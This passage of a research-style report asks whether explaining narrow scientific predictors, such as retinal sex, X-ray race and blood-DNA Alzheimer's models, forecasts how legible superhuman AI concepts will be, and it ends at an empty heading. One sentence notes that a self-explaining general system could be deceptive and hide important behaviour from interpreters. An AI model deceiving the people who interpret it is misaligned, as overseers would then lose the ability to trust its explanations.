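# Whether Narrow Scientific Predictors Are a Valid Reference Class for the Legibility of Superhuman AI Concepts

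## The question and the ideas it depends on

A neural network is a computer model with many adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The network's builders choose the examples and the procedure, but they often cannot say what the finished network has learned to respond to. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

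The gap is starkest where a network does something that no person can. Some models predict things from scientific data that specialists cannot, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Call such a model a narrow scientific predictor: it learns from the data of one scientific field and predicts a specified quantity or label there. Scientists have gone looking for what these models found, with mixed success, and it is tempting to treat their record as a preview of something larger. AI developers are working towards superhuman general systems, meaning AI systems that outperform the best humans across most kinds of intellectual work. People will want to know what such a system is basing its decisions on. The tempting inference runs like this:

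1. Some neural networks beat experts at a scientific task.
2. Researchers tried to learn what those networks had found and the experts had missed.
3. The researchers succeeded to some degree.
4. So people will succeed to a similar degree with the concepts of superhuman general systems.

The last line of the list is a forecast based on the history in the lines before it, and it depends on two conditions that the list leaves out. First, superhuman general systems would have to resemble the scientific predictors in whatever respects determined the outcome. Second, "some degree" would have to mean something definite, because researchers can name what a network responds to and still be unable to do most of what they wanted the name for. Few authors have addressed this inference directly. Most of the relevant arguments concern language models or interpretability in general, and their authors did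 not extend them to scientific predictors.

### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes someone uses to forecast a new case. Life insurers use reference classes to estimate a customer's risk of death. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) imagine an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within twelve months. The insurer can't get this probability from facts about Alice alone, so it looks at past customers who resemble her in age, weight, medical history and so on, and counts how many of them died within a year.

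Alice's risk of dying is hard to estimate because she belongs to many groups with different death rates. Suppose that the yearly death rate is 4 in 1,000 for women her age, 1 in 1,000 for regular long-distance runners, and 20 in 1,000 for people with her heart condition (these figures are invented). Alice belongs to all three groups. Counting only past customers exactly like her does not help, because there are none. Roth and Tolbert adapt their formal statement of the problem from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. They show that the problem shrinks for a model that makes predictions about thousands of people, because its errors show up in the data. A forecast about the first superhuman general systems can't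 be checked against a comparable set of outcomes.

Those systems would also belong to many classes at once. Like the scientific predictors, they would be networks that beat experts. They would probably also be descendants of language models, whose internal activity researchers have studied far more closely. More loosely, they would be experts with something to explain to people who know less. Researchers' success at understanding differs from class to class, and the arithmetic of forecasting doesn't determine which class is the right one.

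There is still good reason to take scientific predictors seriously. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability research starts from a property people can already specify, such as sentiment or truthfulness, and then searches a model for it. Such research provides little evidence about properties nobody has thought of. A predictor that outperforms every specialist has presumably learned something the specialists had not, so trying to explain it is a real test of whether people can understand an unfamiliar concept. The comparison then depends on the disanalogies, which are the differences between the past cases and the new one that could change the outcome.

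### Concepts, features and the alien remainder

A concept here means a distinction that a person or a model draws and uses in predictions or decisions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of a chess program, defines a concept more strictly, as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains no irrelevant information. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use the concept to identify birds and can teach it to someone else, who can then do the same.

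A feature is a pattern in a model's input or internal activity that carries information the model uses. Researchers use the word inconsistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can refer to single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity, or components of a circuit, among other things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that it can mean either the vehicle (the internal pattern) or the content (what the pattern is about). This report uses "feature" to mean the vehicle, which may or may not match a concept that any human has.

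"Uses" also has strict requirements. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The activity must correlate with the property. Removing the information about the property must make the model worse at its task. Inserting that information where it does not belong must make the model more likely to mistake its input for something with the property.

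Ayonrinde and Jaburi also supply the picture that the question depends on. It has two overlapping circles, one for the concepts a machine uses and one for the concepts humans have. People can immediately understand the concepts in the overlap. They could come to understand some of the machine's other concepts with effort, a good explanation or an effective translation, which expresses the concept in human terms, using either existing words or new ones that people can learn. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's behaviour but which humans cannot understand even with good explanations. If alien concepts are numerous or important, there is a firm limit to what interpretability can achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they are neither, a position they call explanatory optimism.

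In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share would differ on close inspection. For example, a network's concept of "positive sentiment" may match a reader's on most film reviews but differ on unusual ones.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument about how big the alien region is. There are 2^N ways to sort a network's N possible internal states into two groups, far more than people could ever describe compactly. But nearly all of these sortings are arbitrary, and no network uses them. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the argument therefore doesn't show whether trained networks contain alien concepts.

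The record of scientific predictors is uneven evidence about which concepts are learnable and which are alien. When researchers come to understand a concept that a predictor found, that concept was learnable. When they fail, the concept may be alien, or they may have run out of money, data or interest, so counting failures can overstate how many concepts are alien. Methods that start from human labels mostly find concepts people can already name, so counting successes can have the opposite effect and make a model's concepts look more familiar than they are.

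### Four grades of legibility

Legibility is the degree to which people can come to understand a model's concept with feasible effort. It covers four achievements: naming the feature, matching the model's performance using named features, teaching people to use the feature, and explaining what causes it in the world. People can achieve some of these without the others.

Researchers train a network to predict from photographs of oak leaves which trees will die in the next drought. Foresters shown the same photographs do no better than chance, but the network reaches an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the network ranks a tree that died above one that survived nine times in ten. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

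Someone suspects that the oak network responds to the angle at which the small veins branch. A probe can test part of this. It is a simple classifier trained to use another network's internal activity to predict a property the researchers have chosen. If the probe recovers the vein angle, the information is present in that activity, but the oak network may still not use it.

Researchers without a hypothesis to test can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break a model's internal activity into many features. It turns the activity h into a long list of numbers z, one per feature and most of them zero, and reconstructs h as b + Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z). The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and Ω(z), weighted by λ, penalises activating many features at once. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*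 (2024) describes the method as the reverse of probing, because researchers don't have to choose a property beforehand. After training, a person or another model examines what activates each feature and labels it.

Suppose interventions confirm the suspicion that the network uses vein angle, so the researchers have named a feature. They then measure the angle directly and find that it is wider in the trees that died, with an effect size of 0.4, meaning that the difference between the two groups' averages is 0.4 times the spread within the groups. With a large enough sample, they could be quite certain that the difference is real, but the angle would still be of little use for telling a tree that died from one that survived. If the angles in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an effect size d gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.4, the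 AUC is 0.61.

Distillation into named features means building a simple model from human-defined quantities to see how much of the original's performance it recovers. A simple model using vein angle alone scores 0.61, compared with the network's 0.90. Closing the gap would take about twenty measurements of the same strength, all unrelated to one another. So the researchers have named a feature but are far from reproducing the network's performance. Even a simple model that did score 0.90 might work differently from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match as well.

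The foresters cannot see a two-degree difference in the angle of a vein, so knowing the name does not help them. Nobody knows why oaks with wide-angled veins die from lack of water. The cause might be how the leaf carries water, or a soil type that affects both vein angle and survival.

People can reach one grade without the others, and in almost any order. For example, the foresters might reach teaching without naming if they studied a thousand photographs with the answers on the back. After a week, they might score 0.75 without being able to say what they are looking at.

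Work on language models gives reasons to treat the achievements separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and distinguished four outcomes of their own: whether the method recovers the structure it was looking for, whether a feature's description predicts its behaviour, whether an explanation identifies computations the model actually performs, and whether the features are useful for a task. None of these guarantees another. Features seem especially easy to name without being understood. Lamsiyah and colleagues report tests in which standard interpretability scores were similar for trained models and models with randomised weights. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many features whose automatic labels did not fit what the features did. Pierucci and colleagues add that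 researchers can locate a representation, strengthen or weaken it and measure the effects without being able to say what it means, and so without being able to name it.

### Three differences whose direction is not obvious

Narrow scientific predictors differ from superhuman general systems in at least three ways that could affect legibility. The predictors were trained on a narrow target. The scientists who studied them already had a rich vocabulary for the subject. Those scientists were also motivated to understand what the predictors had learned, and the predictors had no part in the explaining. These differences do not all bias the record in the same direction, whether toward optimism or pessimism about legibility.

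A model with a narrow target, such as a single label, can rely on any correlation that helps, even one that is meaningless elsewhere. A model trained on thousands of tasks has reason to form concepts that are useful for many of them, and people may have formed the same concepts. But breadth also allows concepts that combine fields in ways no person has. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher. On this account, weak networks rely on muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. Concepts become crisper as networks improve, until about human level, after which they stay crisp but become alien. Olah's evidence came from image classifiers well below human level, so the later part of this progression is conjecture. It is also unclear where a scientific predictor would fall in the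 progression, since it is superhuman at one task and useless at all others.

Vocabulary complicates the comparison just as much. Medicine had names for the parts of the eye before anyone trained a network on retinal images, while a superhuman system may draw distinctions in areas that have no established terms. But today's general systems learn largely from human writing, so they pick up the vocabulary of every field that has one. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines pass human performance, but they think people can narrow it by coining words for machine concepts.

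A general system can answer questions about itself, which a retina model cannot do. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using such a system as a teacher that keeps track of what its student has understood. They concede that the approach fits cooperative models and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. This risk of deception does not arise with a retina model.

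## What happened when scientists tried to explain three predictors

The oak network is fictional, and real cases are messier. Three real networks have enough published work to assess. One predicts a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, one predicts a patient's race from an X-ray, and one predicts Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Researchers have made a serious attempt to find out how each one makes its predictions.

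### Sex from retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It predicted traits including the patient's age, blood pressure and sex, with an AUC of 0.97 for sex. Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs held this information. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked which was the man's. They picked correctly 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

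Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the 0.97 result. Korot and colleagues have since reached 0.93 with about 174,000 training photographs, so the ability is real. Networks trained on a few thousand photographs reach only about 0.72. This strong dependence on data would make sense if the signal were spread over many weak cues, because a network needs many examples to learn each one.

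Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. When the network predicted sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the sampled photographs, and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps show where the important features are, but not what they are. The disc might matter because of its size, colour, outline or something nobody has a word for.

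Delavari and colleagues used such pictures to form hypotheses, which they then tested. They trained their own network on 3,306 photographs, and it scored 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. They made heat maps and altered photographs step by step to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". The "male" versions developed thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the "female" versions, the disc faded. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 measurable hypotheses.

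Nine of the 14 held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up on another 400. Men's eyes had a greater total blood vessel length, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper temple-side quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

The effect size for the number of branches fell from 1.07 in the first hundred photographs to 0.27 in the second round of testing, which used 400 more. Only large differences are detectable in a small sample, and they are large partly by luck. On the larger set, the five effect sizes ranged from 0.19 to 0.30.

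How far do five such differences go towards an AUC of 0.97? If the measurements follow bell curves and are independent of one another, their effect sizes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55

The formula used for the oak leaves converts that to an AUC of about 0.65. An AUC of 0.97 requires a combined effect size of about 2.7, which would take well over a hundred unrelated differences of this average strength. The same calculation with the effect sizes from the first hundred photographs would have given an AUC of about 0.90, and the model's performance would have seemed almost fully explained.

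This estimate is rough because four of the five measurements describe the same tree of vessels and overlap heavily. Treating those four as one lowers the estimate to about 0.61. The 0.97 also came from a different and much larger dataset than the 400 photographs, which came from a hospital in Vancouver.

People can learn to use these differences, small as they are. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, the ophthalmologists chose the man's eye 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. Scores on mixed pairs are equivalent to AUCs, so both groups ended at about 0.66, close to the 0.65 that the effect sizes predict. Delavari and colleagues report an effect size of 2.6 for the ophthalmologists' gain of 14 percentage points. This effect size is large because it compares the gain with the spread between people's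 scores, which was narrow.

Specialist experience gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, a notoriously hard skill that novices learned quickly once someone had found a distinguishing feature and explained it to them. On this view, the feature is hard to find but easy to teach. Their study can't quite establish this, because every participant both heard the explanation and practised on 50 pairs with the right answers marked, and practice alone may have taught them something.

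A bigger gap in the argument is that Delavari and colleagues measured the five differences in eyes but did not test whether any network relies on them. They suggest that their trained observers learned everything that could be learned from their own network, since people and network scored about the same. But that network was far weaker than the one that reached an AUC of 0.97, so whatever raises the AUC from around 0.7 to that level is still unexplained. Better image generation might help. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes a 2024 method by Lang and colleagues that trains an image generator alongside the classifier and automatically picks out the visual attributes that most influence the classifier. Experts still have to work out what each attribute is, and the method can't establish causes.

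A group in Japan started instead with features ophthalmologists already know how to measure. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy eyes photographed on the island of Kumejima. They recorded the angles of the main vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue at nine spots. A regression then weighted the measurements and added them up to predict sex. Across this and earlier studies, the group found that women had more oval discs, vessels that ran closer to the centre of vision, and a greener colour around the disc. Delavari and colleagues, who started from a network, also found a colour difference around the disc, which is some reassurance that both groups found something real.

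The regression does much better than five differences. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 80.4% for the regression and 97% for the network. The 97% is an area under the curve (AUC), and the 80.4% probably is too, since AUC is the group's stated measure of accuracy. The averages also fit: on a scale from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a spread of 0.23 in each group, which works out to an AUC of about 0.81.

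An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a combined effect size of 1.2, less than half of what an AUC of 0.97 requires. Some of the shortfall could be due to differences between the sets of eyes rather than to the measurements, because the group did not run the network that scored 0.97 on the Kumejima photographs. But Yamashita and colleagues don't claim to have closed the gap. In 2024 they wrote that identifying the factors behind the network's success had "proved impossible", and in 2026 that the decisive features "remain elusive".

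Researchers have only leads on why men's and women's retinas differ. Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas by the regression's scale had slightly longer eyeballs, with correlations of 0.12 for men and 0.13 for women. Height made no difference. Sex hormones are another candidate, because the measurements predict sex better in older children than in younger ones. In the 2026 study, women over 50 with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine retinas than those without, but men and women in their forties did not show this pattern. Yamashita and colleagues offer a hormonal explanation, which they call hypothetical.

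### Self-reported race from X-rays

Race is a stranger target than sex because it is a social category, and radiologists generally believe that it can't be identified from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when a network trained on one hospital system's images was tested on another's. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

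The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. For some, they tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone, without the image. For others, they removed the factor from the images or the patient group and checked whether an image network could still predict race.

| Suspected source | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from it alone | 0.54 |
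| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 and 0.57 (two datasets) |
| Average brightness of different tissues | Predict race from it alone | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | Predict race from all of them together | 0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image, then use an image network | 0.96 and 0.94 (two datasets) |
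| Diagnoses | Use an image network on patients with no finding | 0.94 |
| Diagnoses | Train an image network on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |

None of the suspected features predicts race well alone, and several combined reach only 0.65. But these tests don't fully rule them out, because a diagnosis or a body-mass index is a coarse summary, and a network might detect much finer differences in disease or body build from the image itself. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some combination of such features could account for part of the result.

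The 0.75 in the last row stands out from the other results. The network may rely a good deal on differences in disease, but the score could also reflect a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding much of it and networks trained on less data do worse. The network's 0.94 on patients with nothing wrong in their X-rays is also evidence against disease as the main explanation.

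Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. They filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the network still performed well. When they shrank the images to 4 × 4 pixels, the network still beat chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Removing any one patch of a three-by-three grid barely changed the network's performance, and in most cases it did almost as well with a single patch as with the whole image.

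The last two results explain why the search was so difficult. If nearly every part of an image carries the signal, deleting one part at a time will never locate it. The team concluded that it could not isolate any image feature responsible, possibly because there is no single concept to find.

Later researchers have found pieces of an explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays, and kept only the counts. On average, Black patients' images had more pixels in a dark range that roughly matches background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer in a bright range that roughly matches bone and some organs. From the counts alone, the best model reached an AUC of 0.77 at separating Black patients from everyone else, and 0.70 at separating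 Black from White patients in the pooled data.

The 0.77 probably overstates how well the method works, because it comes from pooling every dataset. MIMIC, a large public dataset from Boston, gives 0.60 by itself, and the remaining datasets together give 0.66. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC images and about 40% of the rest. A model that learned to recognise MIMIC's shades of grey would therefore get better at predicting race without learning anything about race. Hospital differences can't explain the whole result, because the counts reach 0.73 within a single centre in Minnesota. Burns and colleagues say they don't know whether the earlier image networks used this signal.

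How a technician takes the X-ray seems to matter too. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter in *Nature Communications* as evidence that technical settings contribute heavily to race recognition. These settings include the view, which is the direction in which the beam passes through the body. When Burns and colleagues held the scanner model, voltage and exposure constant, a network with access to the full image still scored 0.99. Both results can hold because a network can use a technical difference where one exists and rely on something else where it doesn't.

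In their own experiment, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and then probed it for race. On images from a hospital system the network had not trained on, the probe scored 0.62. The score fell to 0.57 when they blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, and to 0.59 when they cropped the image to a box around the lungs. So some of the racial information lies outside the lungs. On new images from the same dataset as the training images, neither change made much difference. All these scores are far below 0.97, so they are better evidence of what a diagnostic network learns about race incidentally than of how a dedicated race classifier works.

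*RadDiff* (2026) makes the boldest claim about how classifiers predict race from X-rays. It presents a system that describes in plain language how two sets of X-rays differ. The researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then used the system to compare the White and Asian patients the classifier was most confident about. They concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, and that the classifier relies on contextual cues instead of anatomy. This fits Lotter's finding. But two sets of images can differ in ways that a classifier ignores, so describing the differences doesn't establish which ones the classifier used or how much of its performance they explain.

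Evidence from outside the United States points in a similar direction. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) took classifiers trained on American chest X-rays and tested them on seven datasets from India, Japan, China, Vietnam, Brazil and Spain. The sex classifiers mostly still worked, with AUCs above 0.90 on most datasets, but the race classifiers' predictions were far from what national census figures would suggest. Census figures are a crude standard for Brazil or Spain, where a hospital's patients may not match the national population, but a better one for the four Asian countries, where over 99% of the population falls into the American category "Asian".

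This weakens Gichoya and colleagues' argument that networks which work across many hospitals can't be relying on local quirks. All of those hospitals were American, so the cause may lie partly in how American medicine scans different groups of people. In that case, the networks would have found a real pattern that has little to do with bodies. Nobody has settled how much of what the networks detect is anatomical.

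These researchers worried that diagnostic software might treat patients differently by race, so they wanted to find the signal in order to remove it. None of them tried to teach radiologists to recognise race, and they had little reason to.

### Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, much of it from dying cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on such fragments and other human DNA. The training data also included the positions of methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Pleiades first learned to predict the next unit in a sequence, a broader target than a label such as sex. Prima Mente then added a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample.

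Goodfire published an attempt to explain that classifier in 2026, in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire sells interpretability services and presents Prima Mente as a customer on its website. Both companies stand to gain from a success, which is a reason to check the numbers carefully.

Goodfire's researchers could examine the inside of the model, whereas most of the work on retinas and X-rays had relied on the images. Using probes, they first found that the model's activity accurately encodes both a fragment's methylation and its length, but this didn't show which of the two the classifier uses. So they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and estimated how much each resulting feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

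The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Goodfire therefore has stronger grounds than most to say it learned something from a model, rather than finding what it already believed.

Fragment length also has a known biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools. About 147 units of DNA fit around one spool, and about 167 cover the spool plus the link to the next. When a cell dies and its DNA breaks up, the lengths of the pieces tend to reflect this spacing. Inside Pleiades, the activity for different lengths traces a U-shaped curve, and its curvature changes markedly near 147 and 167. The model seems to represent some lengths more precisely than others, though this alone doesn't show that the extra precision helps with diagnosis.

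The researchers then distilled the model into named features. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They chose the measures based partly on the model and partly on cancer research, where other scientists had already linked short fragments to disease. They kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and fitted a simple regression to them. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The regression reached an AUC of 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people.

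With 25 people, that number is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The lower end corresponds to an effect size of about 0.2, no stronger than one of the five retinal differences, and the upper end to about 2.3, approaching the best retinal network. Goodfire reports that fragment length works better on new patients than methylation, which scored 0.55 alone, but methylation's interval runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the two intervals overlap heavily. A regression combining fragment length, methylation and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from scored 0.84, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.97.

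The companies have not reported enough to show how much of the full model's performance the regression matches with its AUC of 0.78. Goodfire describes the full model as comparable to leading protein tests but gives no AUC for it. The abstract of *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the 2025 preprint that introduced the model, reports high accuracy without a figure. The regression could perform nearly as well as the full model, or the gap could be as wide as in the retinal case.

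Goodfire acknowledges that the cause is unknown. Fragment length may reflect the disease or something else that differs between patients and controls, such as how a clinic handled the blood. Testing on a separately collected group guards against some of this, but a group of 25 people is too small to rule out much. The researchers also tried their final regression on patients with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. They interpret this as evidence that the regression detects something specific to Alzheimer's rather than brain disease in general. But it could also have scored this way if it had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples that the Parkinson's samples lacked.

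Goodfire says the fragment-length markers are still undergoing experimental validation. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. Even if that study shows whether Pleiades is useful to doctors, it may not show whether fragment length is the reason.

### Grading the three cases

The grades for naming are the most debatable. Fragment length has the highest grade because the researchers traced it from the classifier's output back to particular features inside the model. They estimated each feature's contribution but did not report the stricter test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for, which is to delete the length information and see whether the diagnosis fails. The retinal differences are better established as facts about eyes, but nobody has linked them to the network that reached 0.97.

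| Case | Naming the feature | Reproducing the performance | Teaching people to use it | Explaining the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | Partly: vessels, disc shape and colour | Partly: about 0.80 against 0.97, on different eyes | Partly: from 52% to 66% correct on pairs | No: hormones and eye length are only leads |
| Race from X-rays | Partly: shades of grey and technical settings | Poorly: at most 0.77 against 0.99 | Not tried | Disputed: anatomy or circumstance |
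| Alzheimer's disease from blood DNA | Mostly: fragment length | Unknown: 0.78, with no AUC for the full model | Not tried | No: disease or an artefact of the samples |

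## Three views of what the record shows

Researchers named at least part of what each predictor had found, but they did not establish a cause in any of the three cases. Superhuman general systems might be about as legible as these predictors, much less legible if the predictors were an easy test, or more legible if they were a hard one. There are serious arguments for each possibility, though few of the people who made them had scientific predictors in mind.

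### The record is representative

People and networks learn about the same world. If that world has a structure that every good predictor must use, very different minds should end up with many of the same concepts, and a retina network's concepts should be about as learnable as a general system's. The claim that minds converge in this way is the natural abstraction hypothesis. It comes from John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it well: an abstraction is a short summary that keeps the information relevant for prediction, and some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds should arrive at them.

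Wentworth's reason for expecting this, which he discusses in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, has to do with information at a distance. Take a box of gas. Each molecule's position affects its neighbours, but collisions soon scramble that influence, so the position is useless to an observer across the room. The observer can use only the temperature, the pressure and a few other totals. Let X be the full state of the gas, Y anything far enough away, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary is complete if

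P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who has the summary f(X) could not predict Y any better by learning the position of every molecule. A mind with limited memory, whether biological or artificial, therefore has a strong reason to find f(X) and ignore the rest.

Wentworth did not apply the hypothesis to scientific predictors, and it fits the three cases unevenly. It fits Pleiades best, because biologists were already measuring the length of DNA fragments and the network came to rely on the same quantity without being directed to. In the retinal case, sex is a good summary because it affects many parts of the body, so a mind that predicts things about bodies has reason to keep track of it. But the researchers already had the concept of sex. They wanted to know which cues reveal it in a photograph, and the hypothesis gives no assurance about those. Slight differences in vessels and colour are the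 sort of local detail that a summary leaves out, so two minds could agree on the summary while relying on different cues.

Wentworth is fairly confident in the hypothesis, but in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) he puts the chance that it basically fails, at least for the concepts that matter, at about 10 to 20%. If it fails, he expects interpretability to yield at best weak correlations that break down in new situations, only partly because the tools are primitive.

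Wentworth mainly wanted to know whether people can direct an AI towards human goals, so he asked whether human concepts translate into the machine's. Legibility requires that the machine's concepts translate into human ones. If a system contained every human concept along with thousands that nobody has thought of, Wentworth's hypothesis would be true, but people might still be unable to follow the system's decisions.

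Explanatory optimism, the position of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, does cover translation from machine to human. Its strong principle is that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to some suitable class. The weak principle replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi state both as conjectures, give no arguments for them, and invite others to prove or refute them.

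The idea rests on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps minds above some threshold can grasp one another's explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define the threshold. The analogy also ignores how much time and memory this takes. A patient person could work through the retina network's arithmetic with pencil and paper and reach its answer without learning anything about eyes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule this out by asking for concise explanations. But they still allow people sufficient time, memory devices and other aids, whereas legibility is about what people can do with feasible effort, so the strong principle could be true of a system that nobody understands in practice.

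They were also writing about general intelligences, and a retina network may not contain explanatory knowledge. They acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on sets of faulty rules of thumb.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives one argument for expecting learnable explanations. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act, and would favour theories that are compact, predict well and need little computation. Bengio and colleagues expect this preference to produce explanations like those of human science, such as short causal mechanisms in mathematics or ordinary language. But the preference is part of the Scientist AI's design, and the retina network was not built to prefer compact theories. Its training rewarded accurate labels, and a hundred weak cues were enough to produce them.

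The most direct evidence on scientific models comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take text strings that encode a molecule as input, and others take the positions of its atoms. The researchers gave the same structures to many models, recorded each model's internal activity, and checked whether structures that produced similar activity in one model also did so in another. The patterns of similarity matched substantially, even between models with different types of input. The better a model was at predicting a material's energy, the more closely its internal activity resembled that of the best model.

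Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many variables are needed to describe each model's internal activity. They found about five for a set of very small molecules and about ten for more varied collections. These small numbers are encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand such models, although a chemist might not be able to name any of the variables.

However, models can share representations that don't match human concepts. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that held little information, and these were alike because the models discarded the same information. Training data also shaped the models' representations more than their design did, so some of the similarity may come from similar data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also reports convergence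 among image and language models, but cites recent work by Gröger and colleagues showing that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

A defender of convergence can point out that Edamadaka and colleagues used four measures, and that a local and a global one gave similar results. They also found that large language models, which learn mostly from human writing, agreed strongly with chemistry models when given molecules as text strings. This links scientific models to models trained on human ideas. But the agreement is between two representations of the same molecules, and a chemist would still have to find out what the directions in either one mean.

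Convergence also doesn't quite imply that the record is representative. If networks and people reliably arrived at the same concepts, the retinal search should have gone better than it did. Someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis therefore has to attribute the poor results to something peculiar to the predictors or the tools. A reader who takes the record at face value should expect partial names, partial reproduction and few known causes, a much less hopeful forecast than Wentworth's or Ayonrinde and Jaburi's arguments suggest.

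### The record is too favourable

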